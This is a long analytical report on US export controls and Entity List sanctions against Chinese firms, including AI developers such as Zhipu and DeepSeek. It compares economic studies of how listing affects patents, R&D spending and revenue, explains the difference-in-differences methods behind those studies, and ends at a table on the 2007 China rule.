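# How broad sanctions on AI firms affect research direction, the spread of capability and safety cooperation

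## The restrictions and how their effects are measured

The United States restricts trade with and investment in more than a thousand named Chinese companies, including several of China's best-known AI developers. The restrictions come from a handful of lists and rules, which different departments run under different laws. Officials justify them mainly as a way to keep American technology from the Chinese military and security services. The press tends to call them all sanctions, but most are legally export controls or investment rules, and few ban all dealings with a company.

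So far the US government has mostly restricted AI firms one at a time. The nearest example of a broad restriction, meaning one that covers most of a country's AI firms, is a rule on computing power based on where a firm has its headquarters, and it dates only from November 2026. Economists have instead studied individual firms, most of which the government listed before large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) became the industry's main product. How far those studies apply to today's AI developers depends on what the restrictions forbid and how the economists estimate their effects.

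### What each instrument forbids

The most used instrument is the Entity List, maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. Anyone sending a firm on the list (a "listed firm") goods, software or technology that fall under US export regulations needs a licence first. This applies to shipments from the United States, re-exports from third countries and transfers inside China.

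Exports that require a licence can still be approved, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches a review policy to every entry, and for most Chinese firms that policy is a "presumption of denial". BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) provided for case-by-case review of a few items, such as gear that protects against chemical or biological agents, and presumed denial for everything else. Some later entries carry a stricter "policy of denial". The list restricts only what can be supplied to the firm and does not stop Americans from buying its products, investing in it or downloading its models.

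A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by Treasury where appropriate, decides which firms go on the Entity List. It can add a firm by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add a firm, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the firm has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS relied on risk when it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, citing the danger that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not allege that any diversion had taken place.

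*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) describes most of the other instruments. The three economists who wrote it work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The table below draws on their account, with the current size of the Pentagon's list taken from Liu (2026), *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, and the last row from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

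| Instrument | Department | What it does | Chinese firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS) | Requires a licence to send the firm controlled US goods, software or technology | More than 1,000 |
| SDN list (Specially Designated Nationals) | Treasury | Blocks the firm's US assets and bars Americans from dealing with it at all | A substantial number, mostly over weapons proliferation or ties to Iran, North Korea or Russia |
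| Chinese military companies list (Section 1260H) | Defense | Restricts US defence contractors' business with the firm; no export control | 188 in June 2026 |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list | Treasury | Bars US portfolio investment in the firm; no export control | Several dozen |
| Outbound investment rule | Treasury | Stops US investors from funding certain foreign firms or activities, or makes them report it | Varies with the activity |
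| Headquarters-based compute rule | Commerce (BIS) | Requires a licence for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms with headquarters in China and certain other countries | In principle all of them, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems |

Commerce also keeps two smaller lists. One covers military end users and a specific set of items. The other, the Unverified List, names just over a hundred Chinese companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to confirm. A company on this list that refuses an inspection for 60 days moves to the Entity List.

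These measures differ enormously in severity. News coverage tends to blur the differences, so a reader told that the US has "blacklisted" a Chinese AI firm needs to know which list it is on. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, to its list of military companies, which Tencent had joined in January 2025. Liu quotes legal experts who worry about the companies' reputations and about tougher measures later. But the listing did not require American suppliers to get a new licence to sell to Alibaba. Alibaba's shares fell only 1.4 per cent that day, in a weak market, and Baidu's rose slightly.

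### From four firms to more than a thousand

During the Cold War, US export controls mainly restricted which items could go to which countries, barring, for example, sales of missile parts and advanced electronics to the Soviet bloc. The Entity List began in 1997 as a narrow addition to that system, with four entries, to warn exporters about particular buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. As Albertson and colleagues recount, BIS used it sparingly until 2008 and never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018. Since then it has added an average of 140 a year, with peaks of 204 in 2020, 183 in 2023 and 308 in 2024.

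One paper puts the total at over 1,300 Chinese firms listed since 2013, but elsewhere gives 1,227 (entries with an address in China) and 1,097 (China's share of the 3,313 firms now on the list). It does not reconcile the three figures. The discrepancy matters little for most purposes, because any of them makes China the most heavily listed country, slightly ahead of Russia.

The list's purposes widened as it grew. In 2020 BIS listed companies for helping Beijing build up disputed reefs in the South China Sea, a reason unrelated to missile parts. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the list appeals to officials because it lets them apply pressure without escalating to full sanctions like those on Iran or North Korea. That seems right, and it helps explain why the list has become the default tool against AI firms.

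### AI developers on the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the first prominent group of AI software firms to the list on 9 October 2019, when it named 28 Chinese entities: the Xinjiang public security bureau, 19 bodies under it, and eight companies. The companies included SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, known for face recognition, the speech-technology firm iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* (Carter and Crumpler, 2019) described several of them as AI "champions", but the legal ground for listing them was their part in the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities, not how good their AI was.

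By January 2025 the reasoning had changed, and AI research itself had become grounds for listing. BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models now also known as Z.AI, and nine related companies, effective 16 January. Its stated reason, in the Federal Register (2025), was that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied, in a statement that Geopolitechs (2025) reproduced, that it had its own core technology for large models and that listing would "not materially affect our business", though it had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers.

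In the same notice, BIS removed three Indian nuclear bodies from the list, saying this would reduce barriers to energy cooperation, including joint research and development. The agency therefore accepts that a listing can hinder joint research, at least where it wants that research to happen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, to the Entity List with effect from 25 March 2025. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the institute had sought American items in support of military modernisation and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. Its entry is marked "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to certain products made outside the United States. This matters a good deal to an AI developer because chips are its most important input, and factories in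 Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

That rule also listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a server and cloud company whose parent had been on the list since March 2023. BIS had therefore restricted the parent for two years without restricting these subsidiaries. In September 2025 the agency tried to close all such gaps with an "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms. The Wire China estimated that the rule expanded the list by more than 20,000 companies. Beijing was furious, and BIS suspended the rule for a year that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

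DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose cheap and capable models startled the industry in early 2025, is notably missing from the blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a June 2026 Reuters report that the interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. According to the report, the administration held the listings back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. This account rests on two unnamed people whom Reuters described as familiar with the matter, but it fits the public record. Ferra.ru's *США отложили внесение китайского ИИ DeepSeek в чёрный список* (2026), citing CNBC, noted that BIS had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in ten years.

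In November 2026 the agency added only Megaspeed and the six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Neither DeepSeek nor CXMT is among them, and DeepSeek still appears to be off the list as of early December 2026. Officials have prepared a mass listing of China's AI firms but have not carried it out.

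### Comparing listed firms with unlisted ones

After the June report, Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that export controls tend to speed up Chinese companies' own innovation (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). Zhipu claimed that listing would make little difference, while American officials presumably expect it to hurt. All three views depend on what listed firms would have done if BIS had not restricted them, which nobody can observe. Comparing a firm before and after its listing does not isolate the effect, because Chinese technology firms were already growing and the state was subsidising many of them.

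The usual answer is difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change over time in listed firms and subtracts the change over the same period in similar unlisted firms:

effect = (listed, after − listed, before) − (unlisted, after − unlisted, before)

Suppose listed firms spend an average of 500 million yuan a year on research and development (R&D) before listing and 600 million after, while similar unlisted firms go from 400 million to 450 million over the same period. Assuming listed firms' spending would also have risen by 50 million without the listing, the estimated effect of listing is 100 − 50 = 50 million yuan a year.

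This method depends on the assumption that, without the listing, listed firms would have changed by as much as unlisted firms did. Economists call this parallel trends. The two groups may start at different levels, but they must have been changing at the same rate.

This is hard to satisfy for the Entity List, because the committee chooses firms that are strong in technologies the US government considers important. Such firms would probably have raised their research budgets faster than the rest of their industry even without being listed. A study that compares them with ordinary firms will then wrongly attribute that faster growth to the listing. The bias can also run in the other direction if BIS lists firms at the peak of a boom that is about to end.

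The difference in size between listed and unlisted firms makes the problem worse. In the data that Albertson and colleagues assembled, firms that were later listed had average revenue of about 700 million yuan, five times the average for unlisted firms in the same industries. Suppose the comparison group in the earlier example were made up of smaller firms, whose R&D spending rises from 100 to 130 million yuan, while the listed firms' spending still rises by 100 million, or 20 per cent. The estimated effect of listing is then 100 − 30 = +70 million yuan, but in growth rates it is 20 − 30 = −10 percentage points. From the same four numbers, one researcher could report that listing stimulates research and another that it holds research back, without either making an arithmetic error. Albertson and colleagues address this by narrowing some 115,000 unlisted firms to about 2,100 that resemble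 the listed ones, with average revenue of 578 million yuan. That is much closer to the listed firms' average, but firms with similar balance sheets may still have looked different to Washington or Beijing.

Researchers can partly check the parallel-trends assumption by testing whether listed firms and the comparison group followed similar trends in the years before listing. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but the check cannot detect a change that begins at the same time as the listing, such as a new Chinese subsidy for the listed firms. The estimate would then combine the effects of the listing and Beijing's response. For some policy questions that combined effect is the right one to measure, since Beijing would presumably respond to future listings too.

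The method also requires that firms not react before the official listing date. Many listings come as a surprise because BIS can list a firm without advance notice or public comment, but a firm that sees its rivals listed may start stockpiling chips. DeepSeek is an extreme case. It has been public knowledge since June 2026 that its listing is approved and pending, so sensible managers would already be acting as if it had happened. A future study that counts those months as "before" the listing will understate its effect.

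The policy must also leave the comparison group unaffected, and there is evidence that it often doesn't. Albertson and colleagues cite Crosignani and co-authors, who found that American suppliers of a newly restricted Chinese firm stopped exporting to Chinese customers altogether. The gap between listed and unlisted firms understates the effect of listing if unlisted firms also lose their suppliers, and overstates it if they pick up the listed firms' lost customers.

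Finally, BIS lists firms in different years. An ordinary regression on such data ends up using firms listed in 2019 as a yardstick for firms listed in 2022, although the earlier group is itself still adjusting. Recent studies avoid this. Albertson and colleagues use a method that the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021, which estimates a separate effect for each group of firms first listed in year g, in each later year t:

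ATT(g, t) = average of (outcome in t with listing − outcome in t without listing), over firms first listed in g

The second term cannot be observed, so the method estimates it. It compares each listed firm's change since the year before listing with the change over the same period among firms still unlisted in year t. Each unlisted firm gets a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability, given its characteristics, that it belongs to the listed group. Firms that resemble the listed ones therefore count for more. A firm with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, while a firm with p = 0.1 gets about 0.11. The researchers then average the results by years since listing.

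The method becomes unreliable when BIS lists nearly every firm of a certain kind. The probability of listing, p, then approaches 1, the weights become very large, and the estimate depends on a few unusual firms that were not listed. If BIS lists a whole industry, as it would under a broad restriction on AI firms, there are no unlisted firms in that industry to compare with the listed ones.

The data also leave out many listed firms. Albertson and colleagues started with 1,227 Chinese entries, found some financial records for 660 and had enough to analyse 149. They required three years of figures after listing, and their data end in 2024, so no firm listed after 2022 can appear. This excludes Zhipu and every firm added in the busy years of 2023 and 2024. A firm that collapsed soon after its listing would also be excluded, which biases the sample towards survivors. The listed firms in the sample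 had an average of only 637 employees before listing. One company of Huawei's size would have raised that average far higher, so the largest companies must be either missing or trimmed.

### What patents, research budgets and sales record

Even a perfect comparison can show an effect only on the outcome it measures, and studies of the Entity List mostly use outcomes that firms or patent offices already report.

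Patents record inventions that a firm thought worth patenting. They are public, dated and sorted by technology, which makes them the best available record of what a firm was working on. But a filing comes months or years after the work, and a patent count gives trivial and important patents equal weight. Chinese local governments have at times paid firms to file, so a push for self-reliance can raise the number of patents faster than the number of inventions. Patent counts also miss much of what AI developers know about training models, because developers keep much of it secret and publish much of the rest in papers or as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

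R&D spending measures effort rather than results. Suppose a listed firm used to buy a chip-design program from an American supplier and now pays 50 engineers to write an inferior one. Its R&D spending has gone up, but it is worse off. Firms also have some discretion over what they count as R&D, and Chinese tax law gives them an incentive to count more. R&D intensity, a common outcome in this literature, needs particular care. It is R&D spending divided by revenue, so it can rise when revenue falls, even if the firm does no more research. A firm that spends 10 million yuan on research out of revenue of 100 million has an intensity of 10 per cent. If listing cuts its revenue to 60 million and it still spends 10 million, its intensity rises to almost 17 per cent.

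Revenue is harder to inflate and shows directly whether a firm has shrunk, but it is a much weaker measure of technology. State customers can sustain the sales of a firm that is falling behind, and a start-up can build a first-rate model while selling almost nothing. Albertson and colleagues also acknowledge that their data do not show systematically whether listed firms set up new companies to get round the controls or to hold their intellectual property. Where that happens, part of the listed firm's apparent loss in sales or patents has only moved to the new company.

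For an AI developer, better evidence than sales would be how much compute (processing power for training and running models) it can get, how well its models perform, and what its researchers choose to publish. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, is a research institute, so its sales would show almost nothing about how listing affected it.

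## What listing does to a firm's size, R&D and patents

Published studies disagree about whether Chinese firms on the Entity List file fewer patents or more as a result, and whether they raise their research budgets or leave them unchanged. Estimates of the assets a listed firm loses are also far apart, at 6 and 36 per cent. The main reason seems to be that the studies covered different kinds of firm, but that leaves at least one of the conflicts unresolved.

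Four studies give enough detail to compare. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank working paper, counted patents. Albertson and colleagues analysed company accounts. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, and Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied research spending by companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges.

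| Study | Firms | Years | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms with at least three years of patenting; BIS listed them in 2013–2019 | 2006–2021 | Unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed firms, both private and publicly traded | 2012–2024 | About 2,100 unlisted firms with similar accounts | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36%; no clear change in solvency |
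| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT firms; BIS listed them in 2018–2022 | 2015–2022 | The most similar unlisted firm for each listed one | No clear change in R&D spending; assets down about 6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Unlisted firms, with no correction for how BIS picks its targets | R&D intensity up 16.58%; little or no change in patents |

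### Fewer patents at firms with American co-inventors

Cao and colleagues found 182 listed firms in PATSTAT, a worldwide patent database, counting affiliates that share a listed group's name. Their headline estimates use fewer firms because they dropped those that BIS had listed before 2013, for which they could not find a comparable group. They then weighted the unlisted firms so that the two groups had the same average patent history. Before listing, the listed firms filed about 31 patents a year and the comparison firms 28.

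The outcome in their regression is the natural logarithm of a firm's patent applications in a year plus one. (Zero has no logarithm, so without the extra one, years with no patents would drop out.) The coefficient on listing is −0.104. A change in a logarithm is only roughly a percentage change, and the exact conversion is

e^(−0.104) − 1 = 0.901 − 1 = −0.099

which is a fall of 9.9 per cent. For the quality-adjusted figure, Cao and colleagues weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it within three years, relative to similar patents. This gives a coefficient of −0.151 and a fall of 14.0 per cent.

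These are percentages of patents plus one, so the 9.9 per cent figure is about right for firms that file many patents but understates the fall for firms that file few. For a firm that files 30 a year, the estimate implies a fall to about 27. For a firm that files one, it implies a fall to 0.8, or 20 per cent.

The estimate may also be too small, because it comes from an older type of regression. When Cao and colleagues used the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, which copes better with listings in different years, the coefficient was −0.275, a fall of 24 per cent. They call the two results consistent, and both do show a fall, but the newer estimate is more than twice the older one. It is also much less precise. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to one of about 38 per cent, so it doesn't rule out the smaller estimate. Total patents are the only measure that falls clearly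 under both methods. International patents fall clearly only under the older method, and high-technology patents only under the newer one.

Cao and colleagues split the listed firms by whether their patents had ever named a co-inventor in the United States. Firms without such a co-inventor filed more patents after listing, with a coefficient of 0.444. For firms with one, the effect was 0.444 − 0.650 = −0.206, a fall of 19 per cent.

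The first of those numbers converts to a rise of 56 per cent, but it should not be taken at face value, because much of the rise seems to come from firms filing something in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. Among firms that filed at least one patent in a given year, filings show no clear change for those without American co-inventors and still fall by about 16 per cent for those with them. Either way, the whole decline comes from firms that had American co-inventors. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) changed "entirely" to "primarily" when describing this result in a revised version of the paper, although the estimates stayed the same.

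Cao and colleagues think the loss of American co-inventors causes the fall, and they offer some supporting evidence from unlisted firms. Among these firms, having 10 per cent more past American co-inventors is associated with about 4.6 per cent more patents, compared with 2.3 per cent for co-inventors from advanced Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore. But for current co-inventors, the American and Asian figures are almost identical. Firms with American co-inventors may also have depended on the United States in other ways, such as by selling or running a laboratory there. If a listed firm closes a laboratory in California, it loses the patents and the co-inventors together, and we can't tell from patent records which loss led to the other.

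The same study offers only thin evidence that listed firms replaced Americans with Asian partners, though it is sometimes read that way. After listing, the number of American co-inventors per patent fell clearly, and the number of Europeans fell by less. The estimate for advanced Asian economies was a rise of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.052, which is too imprecise to distinguish a rise from a fall. Asian inventors became a larger share of the foreigners on listed firms' patents mainly because there were fewer Americans and Europeans. The 2024 version said listing appeared to have increased collaboration with Asian inventors, but the 2025 revision describes the effect as "much more muted".

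Firms in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock lost almost nothing (−0.163 + 0.156 = −0.007), while the rest lost 15 per cent. Firms also lost less in sectors where China was closer to the technological frontier. Cao and colleagues measured this by China's share of the inventions that Chinese and American firms had filed in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. If they entered that share in percentage points, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the loss disappears once China's share reaches about a fifth.

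### Lower sales and fewer staff

Patents are a poor guide to whether a firm is in trouble. Albertson and colleagues measured firms' condition directly and found that listed firms shrank a great deal. Besides the falls in revenue, staff and total assets, cash fell by 51 per cent and intangible assets (such as patents, licences and software) by 61 per cent. The declines also grew over time. Revenue was down 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five, while employment was down 17 per cent after one year and 64 per cent after five.

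Albertson and colleagues estimated effects on logarithms, as Cao and colleagues did, but they give no conversion formula and tell readers to interpret their estimates as ordinary regression coefficients. They may have already converted the coefficients to percentages. If they simply read −0.58 as "58 per cent", the true falls are smaller than the reported percentages.

| Outcome | Reported fall | True fall if the reported figure is an unconverted coefficient |
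|---|---|---|
| Revenue, average after listing | 58% | 44% |
| Employment, average after listing | 33% | 28% |
| Total assets, average after listing | 36% | 30% |
| Revenue, fifth year | 82% | 56% |
| Employment, fifth year | 64% | 47% |

The right-hand column seems safer to rely on. It is hard to imagine many firms losing 82 per cent of their revenue relative to their peers and remaining as solvent as before, whereas a 56 per cent loss is severe but believable. In both columns the firms became much smaller, so the conclusion that listing hurts them still holds.

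The unchanged solvency is less reassuring because Albertson and colleagues' sample leaves out firms that collapsed soon after listing. A loss has no logarithm either, so their profit regression, which found no clear effect, leaves out loss-making years unless they adjusted for this. That omission might explain why profit per yuan of sales rises after listing in their results even though costs fall by less than revenue.

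An export control restricts what a firm can buy, but it also badly hurts the firm's sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the products get worse without American parts, customers come to see the firm as a risk, or the firm can't make enough to fill its orders. Their data can't distinguish between these. They found that revenue fell soonest in electronics and computing, which presumably rely most on American components. Computer firms cut staff in line with sales, while electronics firms mostly kept their staff and their costs rose.

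### Research budgets

Hayakawa and Yang found no clear sign that listed firms cut R&D, despite shrinking this much, and no sign that they increased it. They paired each listed firm with the unlisted firm most similar in productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and past subsidies. In the year of listing, the listed firms spent 5 or 6 per cent less on R&D than the paired firms, depending on the specification, but the difference was within the margin of error. The journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D*, published in July 2026, has the same conclusion.

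"No clear change" here means that the margin of error on the main estimates runs from a cut of about 15 per cent to a rise of about 4 per cent. That is evidence against a big increase but is consistent with a moderate cut. With the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, the range runs from a cut of roughly 18 per cent to a rise of roughly 20 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

Other economists report that listing stimulates research. Hu and colleagues found that R&D intensity rose by 16.58 per cent, with little or no increase in patents. If both results are right, each patent now takes about 17 per cent more research effort relative to the size of the firm. Hayakawa and Yang describe two 2024 studies that found more innovation at listed firms, measured by R&D relative to assets or by the number of patents. Anwar and co-authors used data from 1997 to 2021, and Shen and co-authors used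 data on high-technology firms from 2007 to 2020. Zhang and co-authors (2025) also found more patents, and economists studying an American control on products from 2007 found more R&D.

Huawei is the favourite example of listing as a spur to research, but its R&D spending is poor evidence that sanctions speed up research. BIS listed the company in 2019. According to the annual reports that Hayakawa and Yang cite, Huawei spent 131.6 billion yuan on R&D that year and 161.5 billion in 2022, an increase of about 7 per cent a year. Its R&D spending had grown faster before listing, from 59.6 billion in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19 per cent a year. This doesn't show that listing slowed Huawei's research, because a company that size could hardly have kept raising its R&D spending by 19 per cent a year.

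### Why the studies disagree

The type of firm probably matters most. Companies traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen tend to be large and can raise money from shareholders. The averages in Hayakawa and Yang's data imply that a typical one has assets of nearly 4 billion yuan, assuming they recorded assets in thousands of yuan. The listed firms in Albertson and colleagues' sample averaged 1.2 billion yuan before listing.

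Albertson and colleagues report that revenue fell by 35 per cent after one year. Hayakawa and Yang find no clear fall in revenue in the year of listing or the year after, and their margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 18 per cent. Both studies cover the listings of 2018 to 2021 and estimate the effect soon after listing, so the difference must come from the firms or the methods. The firms seem the more likely source, especially since Cao and colleagues found that the strongest patenters lost almost nothing. Large, established companies seem to withstand a listing that badly damages a medium-sized one.

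Timing might explain some of the conflicting findings on patents, though not the gap in revenue. A firm that loses a supplier may have to abandon projects at first, then file more patents once it has developed replacements. Several Chinese-language studies report only short-term harm to innovation. Albertson and colleagues also find that intangible assets recover somewhat in the fourth and fifth years, and they guess that new patents are the reason. They find no such recovery in sales or staff, so a firm could regain its old rate of patenting while remaining half its former size. The figures for those later years come only from firms that BIS listed before 2020, so they may not apply to the larger and more varied group it has listed since.

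A decision not to file abroad explains few, if any, of the lost patents. Cao and colleagues counted each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it, and listed firms filed nearly all their inventions in China. A firm that stopped filing abroad but kept filing at home would have left the total unchanged. Firms might still have filed less abroad, since a patent is worth little in a market the firm has left. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), which compares restricted technology fields with unrestricted ones, suggests that Chinese companies filed less in all foreign markets because the American market was shrinking for them.

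Listed firms could be filing more patents of lower quality, which would make sense if officials reward the appearance of self-reliance. That would reconcile a rise in the count with a decline in real innovation. It wouldn't reconcile the findings of Anwar and co-authors with those of Cao and colleagues, though, because Cao and colleagues found a fall even before adjusting for quality. The adjustment is also less reliable than it looks, because it uses citations to patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international patent system, and foreign inventors may cite a blacklisted company less for reasons unrelated to its work.

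A more promising explanation is that the studies counted different kinds of patents. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, which excludes utility models, a lesser type of Chinese patent for small improvements. Hayakawa and Yang describe the earlier studies as using either all the patents a firm applied for or invention patents alone. If listing mainly leads firms to apply for more utility models, a count of all patents could rise while Cao and colleagues' count falls.

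Subsidies clearly play a part. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by "around 23%" in the year of listing, though they too seem to have read coefficients as percentages, and the exact conversion gives 25 to 29 per cent. The increase went mainly to firms facing a presumption of denial and had faded by the following year. Firms that BIS reviewed case by case got no clear increase but built up inventories by about 15 per cent, presumably because they expected the rules to tighten.

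Similarly, sanctioned firms in Russia received extra subsidies, contracts and loans. Albertson and colleagues report that economists there have also disagreed about whether sanctions hurt their targets. But the subsidies in China look too small to account for a large rise in research. The averages in Hayakawa and Yang's data imply that a typical publicly traded firm received about 16 million yuan in subsidies and spent about 85 million on R&D. If its subsidies rose by a quarter and it put every extra yuan into research, its R&D spending would grow by about 5 per cent.

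Hayakawa and Yang attribute the rise that others found in R&D intensity, measured against assets rather than revenue, to assets shrinking while research budgets stayed the same. Shrinking assets would raise the ratio, but a 6 per cent fall raises it by only 1/0.94 − 1, or 6.4 per cent, well short of 16.58 per cent. The fall in assets also disappears when they use the Callaway and Sant'Anna method. They mention in a footnote that Hu and colleagues found an increase in R&D spending itself, which a fall in assets can't explain.

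Hayakawa and Yang criticize that result because Hu and colleagues did not correct for how BIS chooses its targets. The objection is serious, since Hayakawa and Yang found that firms with larger subsidies and higher productivity were more likely to be listed. But when they ran their own comparison without matching, they still found no clear rise in R&D, so the lack of matching can't fully explain why Hu and colleagues got a different result.

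Hayakawa and Yang's definition of a listed firm may be part of the explanation. They treated every publicly traded company in a listed firm's group as listed, although the restrictions did not automatically extend to affiliates at the time. If half of those companies were unaffected, a true rise of 16 per cent in R&D intensity at the firms BIS named would appear as an average rise of about 8 per cent, which is close to the upper limit their data allow. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by dropping the affiliates.

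Some researchers go much further and count whole industries as exposed. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of the U.S. export controls against China*, include firms in a controlled industry even if BIS never listed them, because those firms also face market uncertainty and disrupted supplies. This may be a sensible way to study the wider effects of export controls, but it does not measure what listing does to a firm, so reviews that group it with the other studies mix two questions.

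### Which estimates deserve the most weight

On patents, Cao and colleagues deserve more weight than the studies that found an increase. They matched firms on earlier patenting, the best available guide to how much a firm would have patented anyway. They also checked that the two groups followed similar trends before listing, and they found a decline with two different methods. The size of the decline is uncertain, but 10 to 25 per cent is a reasonable summary. The difference between firms with and without American co-inventors seems more useful than the average because it identifies the firms at risk, though its cause is unclear.

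Albertson and colleagues have the best evidence on size, mainly because they include private companies. Their estimates are more reliable for the first years than for the fifth, and the lower percentages are probably more accurate. On research spending, Hayakawa and Yang are more convincing than Hu and colleagues because they dealt with selection, but their result applies to large, publicly traded firms and mostly to the first year. Combining it with the other two results doesn't show that the typical listed firm loses half its sales and keeps its research budget intact, because nobody has measured R&D at the medium-sized private firms where sales fell most.

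These findings apply only loosely to AI developers. Many Chinese AI researchers trained or worked with Americans, which would make their employers vulnerable, judging by Cao and colleagues' results. But China is near the frontier in AI, and firms in such sectors lost less in the same data. It is unclear from the estimates which of these opposing effects would be larger.

Firm size is a further difficulty, since Huawei is probably missing from all three of the more careful studies. It isn't publicly traded, so Hayakawa and Yang could not include it, and the firms in Albertson and colleagues' sample are far smaller. In Cao and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of listed firms' annual patents drops from 501 in the full sample to 63 in the matched one, almost certainly because the biggest patenters dropped out. The estimates might be a fair guide to what listing would do to a medium-sized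 maker of AI hardware, but they offer very little guidance for a company as large as Alibaba.

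## Domestic substitutes for blocked inputs

When American suppliers stop selling to a Chinese firm, Chinese suppliers may get the orders instead. Critics of export controls argue that this makes the controls self-defeating, because the extra revenue pays for research that lets Chinese industry do without American goods. There is decent evidence for part of this argument. Chinese firms that lost an imported input filed more patents afterwards, and so did the domestic firms that could make it. There is much less evidence that the substitutes were as good as the imports. Chinese makers of AI chips now have about half of their home market, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

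### How a lost import becomes a domestic product

A firm that can no longer buy an American part can run down its stocks, smuggle the part in, buy from another foreign country, redesign its product or turn to a Chinese supplier. The control brings Chinese suppliers new business only in the last case.

The extra sales from an export control matter because developing a product has a large fixed cost. Suppose a Chinese toolmaker must spend 100 million yuan to develop a precision lathe and would earn 200,000 yuan on each one sold, so it needs to sell 500 to break even. If Chinese factories prefer American lathes and the toolmaker expects to sell only 200, it won't start. If an export control raises its expected sales to 800, the project earns 60 million yuan. Once production begins, the toolmaker also learns from its mistakes and from the complaints customers used to take to the American supplier.

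Domestic substitution can fail at several points. A Chinese toolmaker may need a machine that nobody in China can build and that foreign governments also restrict. It may have to scrap most of what it makes, leaving good units scarce and expensive. Or its customers may depend on software written for the American product. Extra demand helps with scrap rates and software, which improve with practice, but it helps much less with missing equipment, at least for some years. Controls also stop Chinese engineers from learning by using the foreign goods.

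### The 2007 China rule

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on a June 2007 rule usually called the "China Military Catch-All Rule". It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Many exporters couldn't work out their customers' military ties and avoided any sale that looked risky. Refusing dealings that the law permits is known as over-compliance.

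The comparison group is the study's best feature. In July 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft covering 77 products. After public comments it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. The controlled products include jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and optical fibre, while the dropped ones include laboratory reagents, textile machinery and multimeters. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported a controlled product before 2007 with firms that had imported a dropped product but no controlled one. Their data cover about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013. Both groups bought foreign goods that the agency had considered restricting, so they should resemble each other more than importers resemble ordinary Chinese manufacturers.

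The split wasn't random, though, because the agency decided which products to drop mainly by their military usefulness, then by how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold them. The Chinese government also cared about military usefulness. Its fifteen-year science plan, launched in 2006, made advanced machine tools and large aircraft national priorities, and the controlled list includes machine tools and jet engines. Liu and colleagues' checks account for state ownership, market concentration and tariffs, but not directly for subsidies, so some of the effect they attribute to the American rule may come from the Chinese plan.

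| Outcome | Firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers: controlled imports from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Buyers: controlled imports from all countries | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Buyers: R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Buyers: all patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
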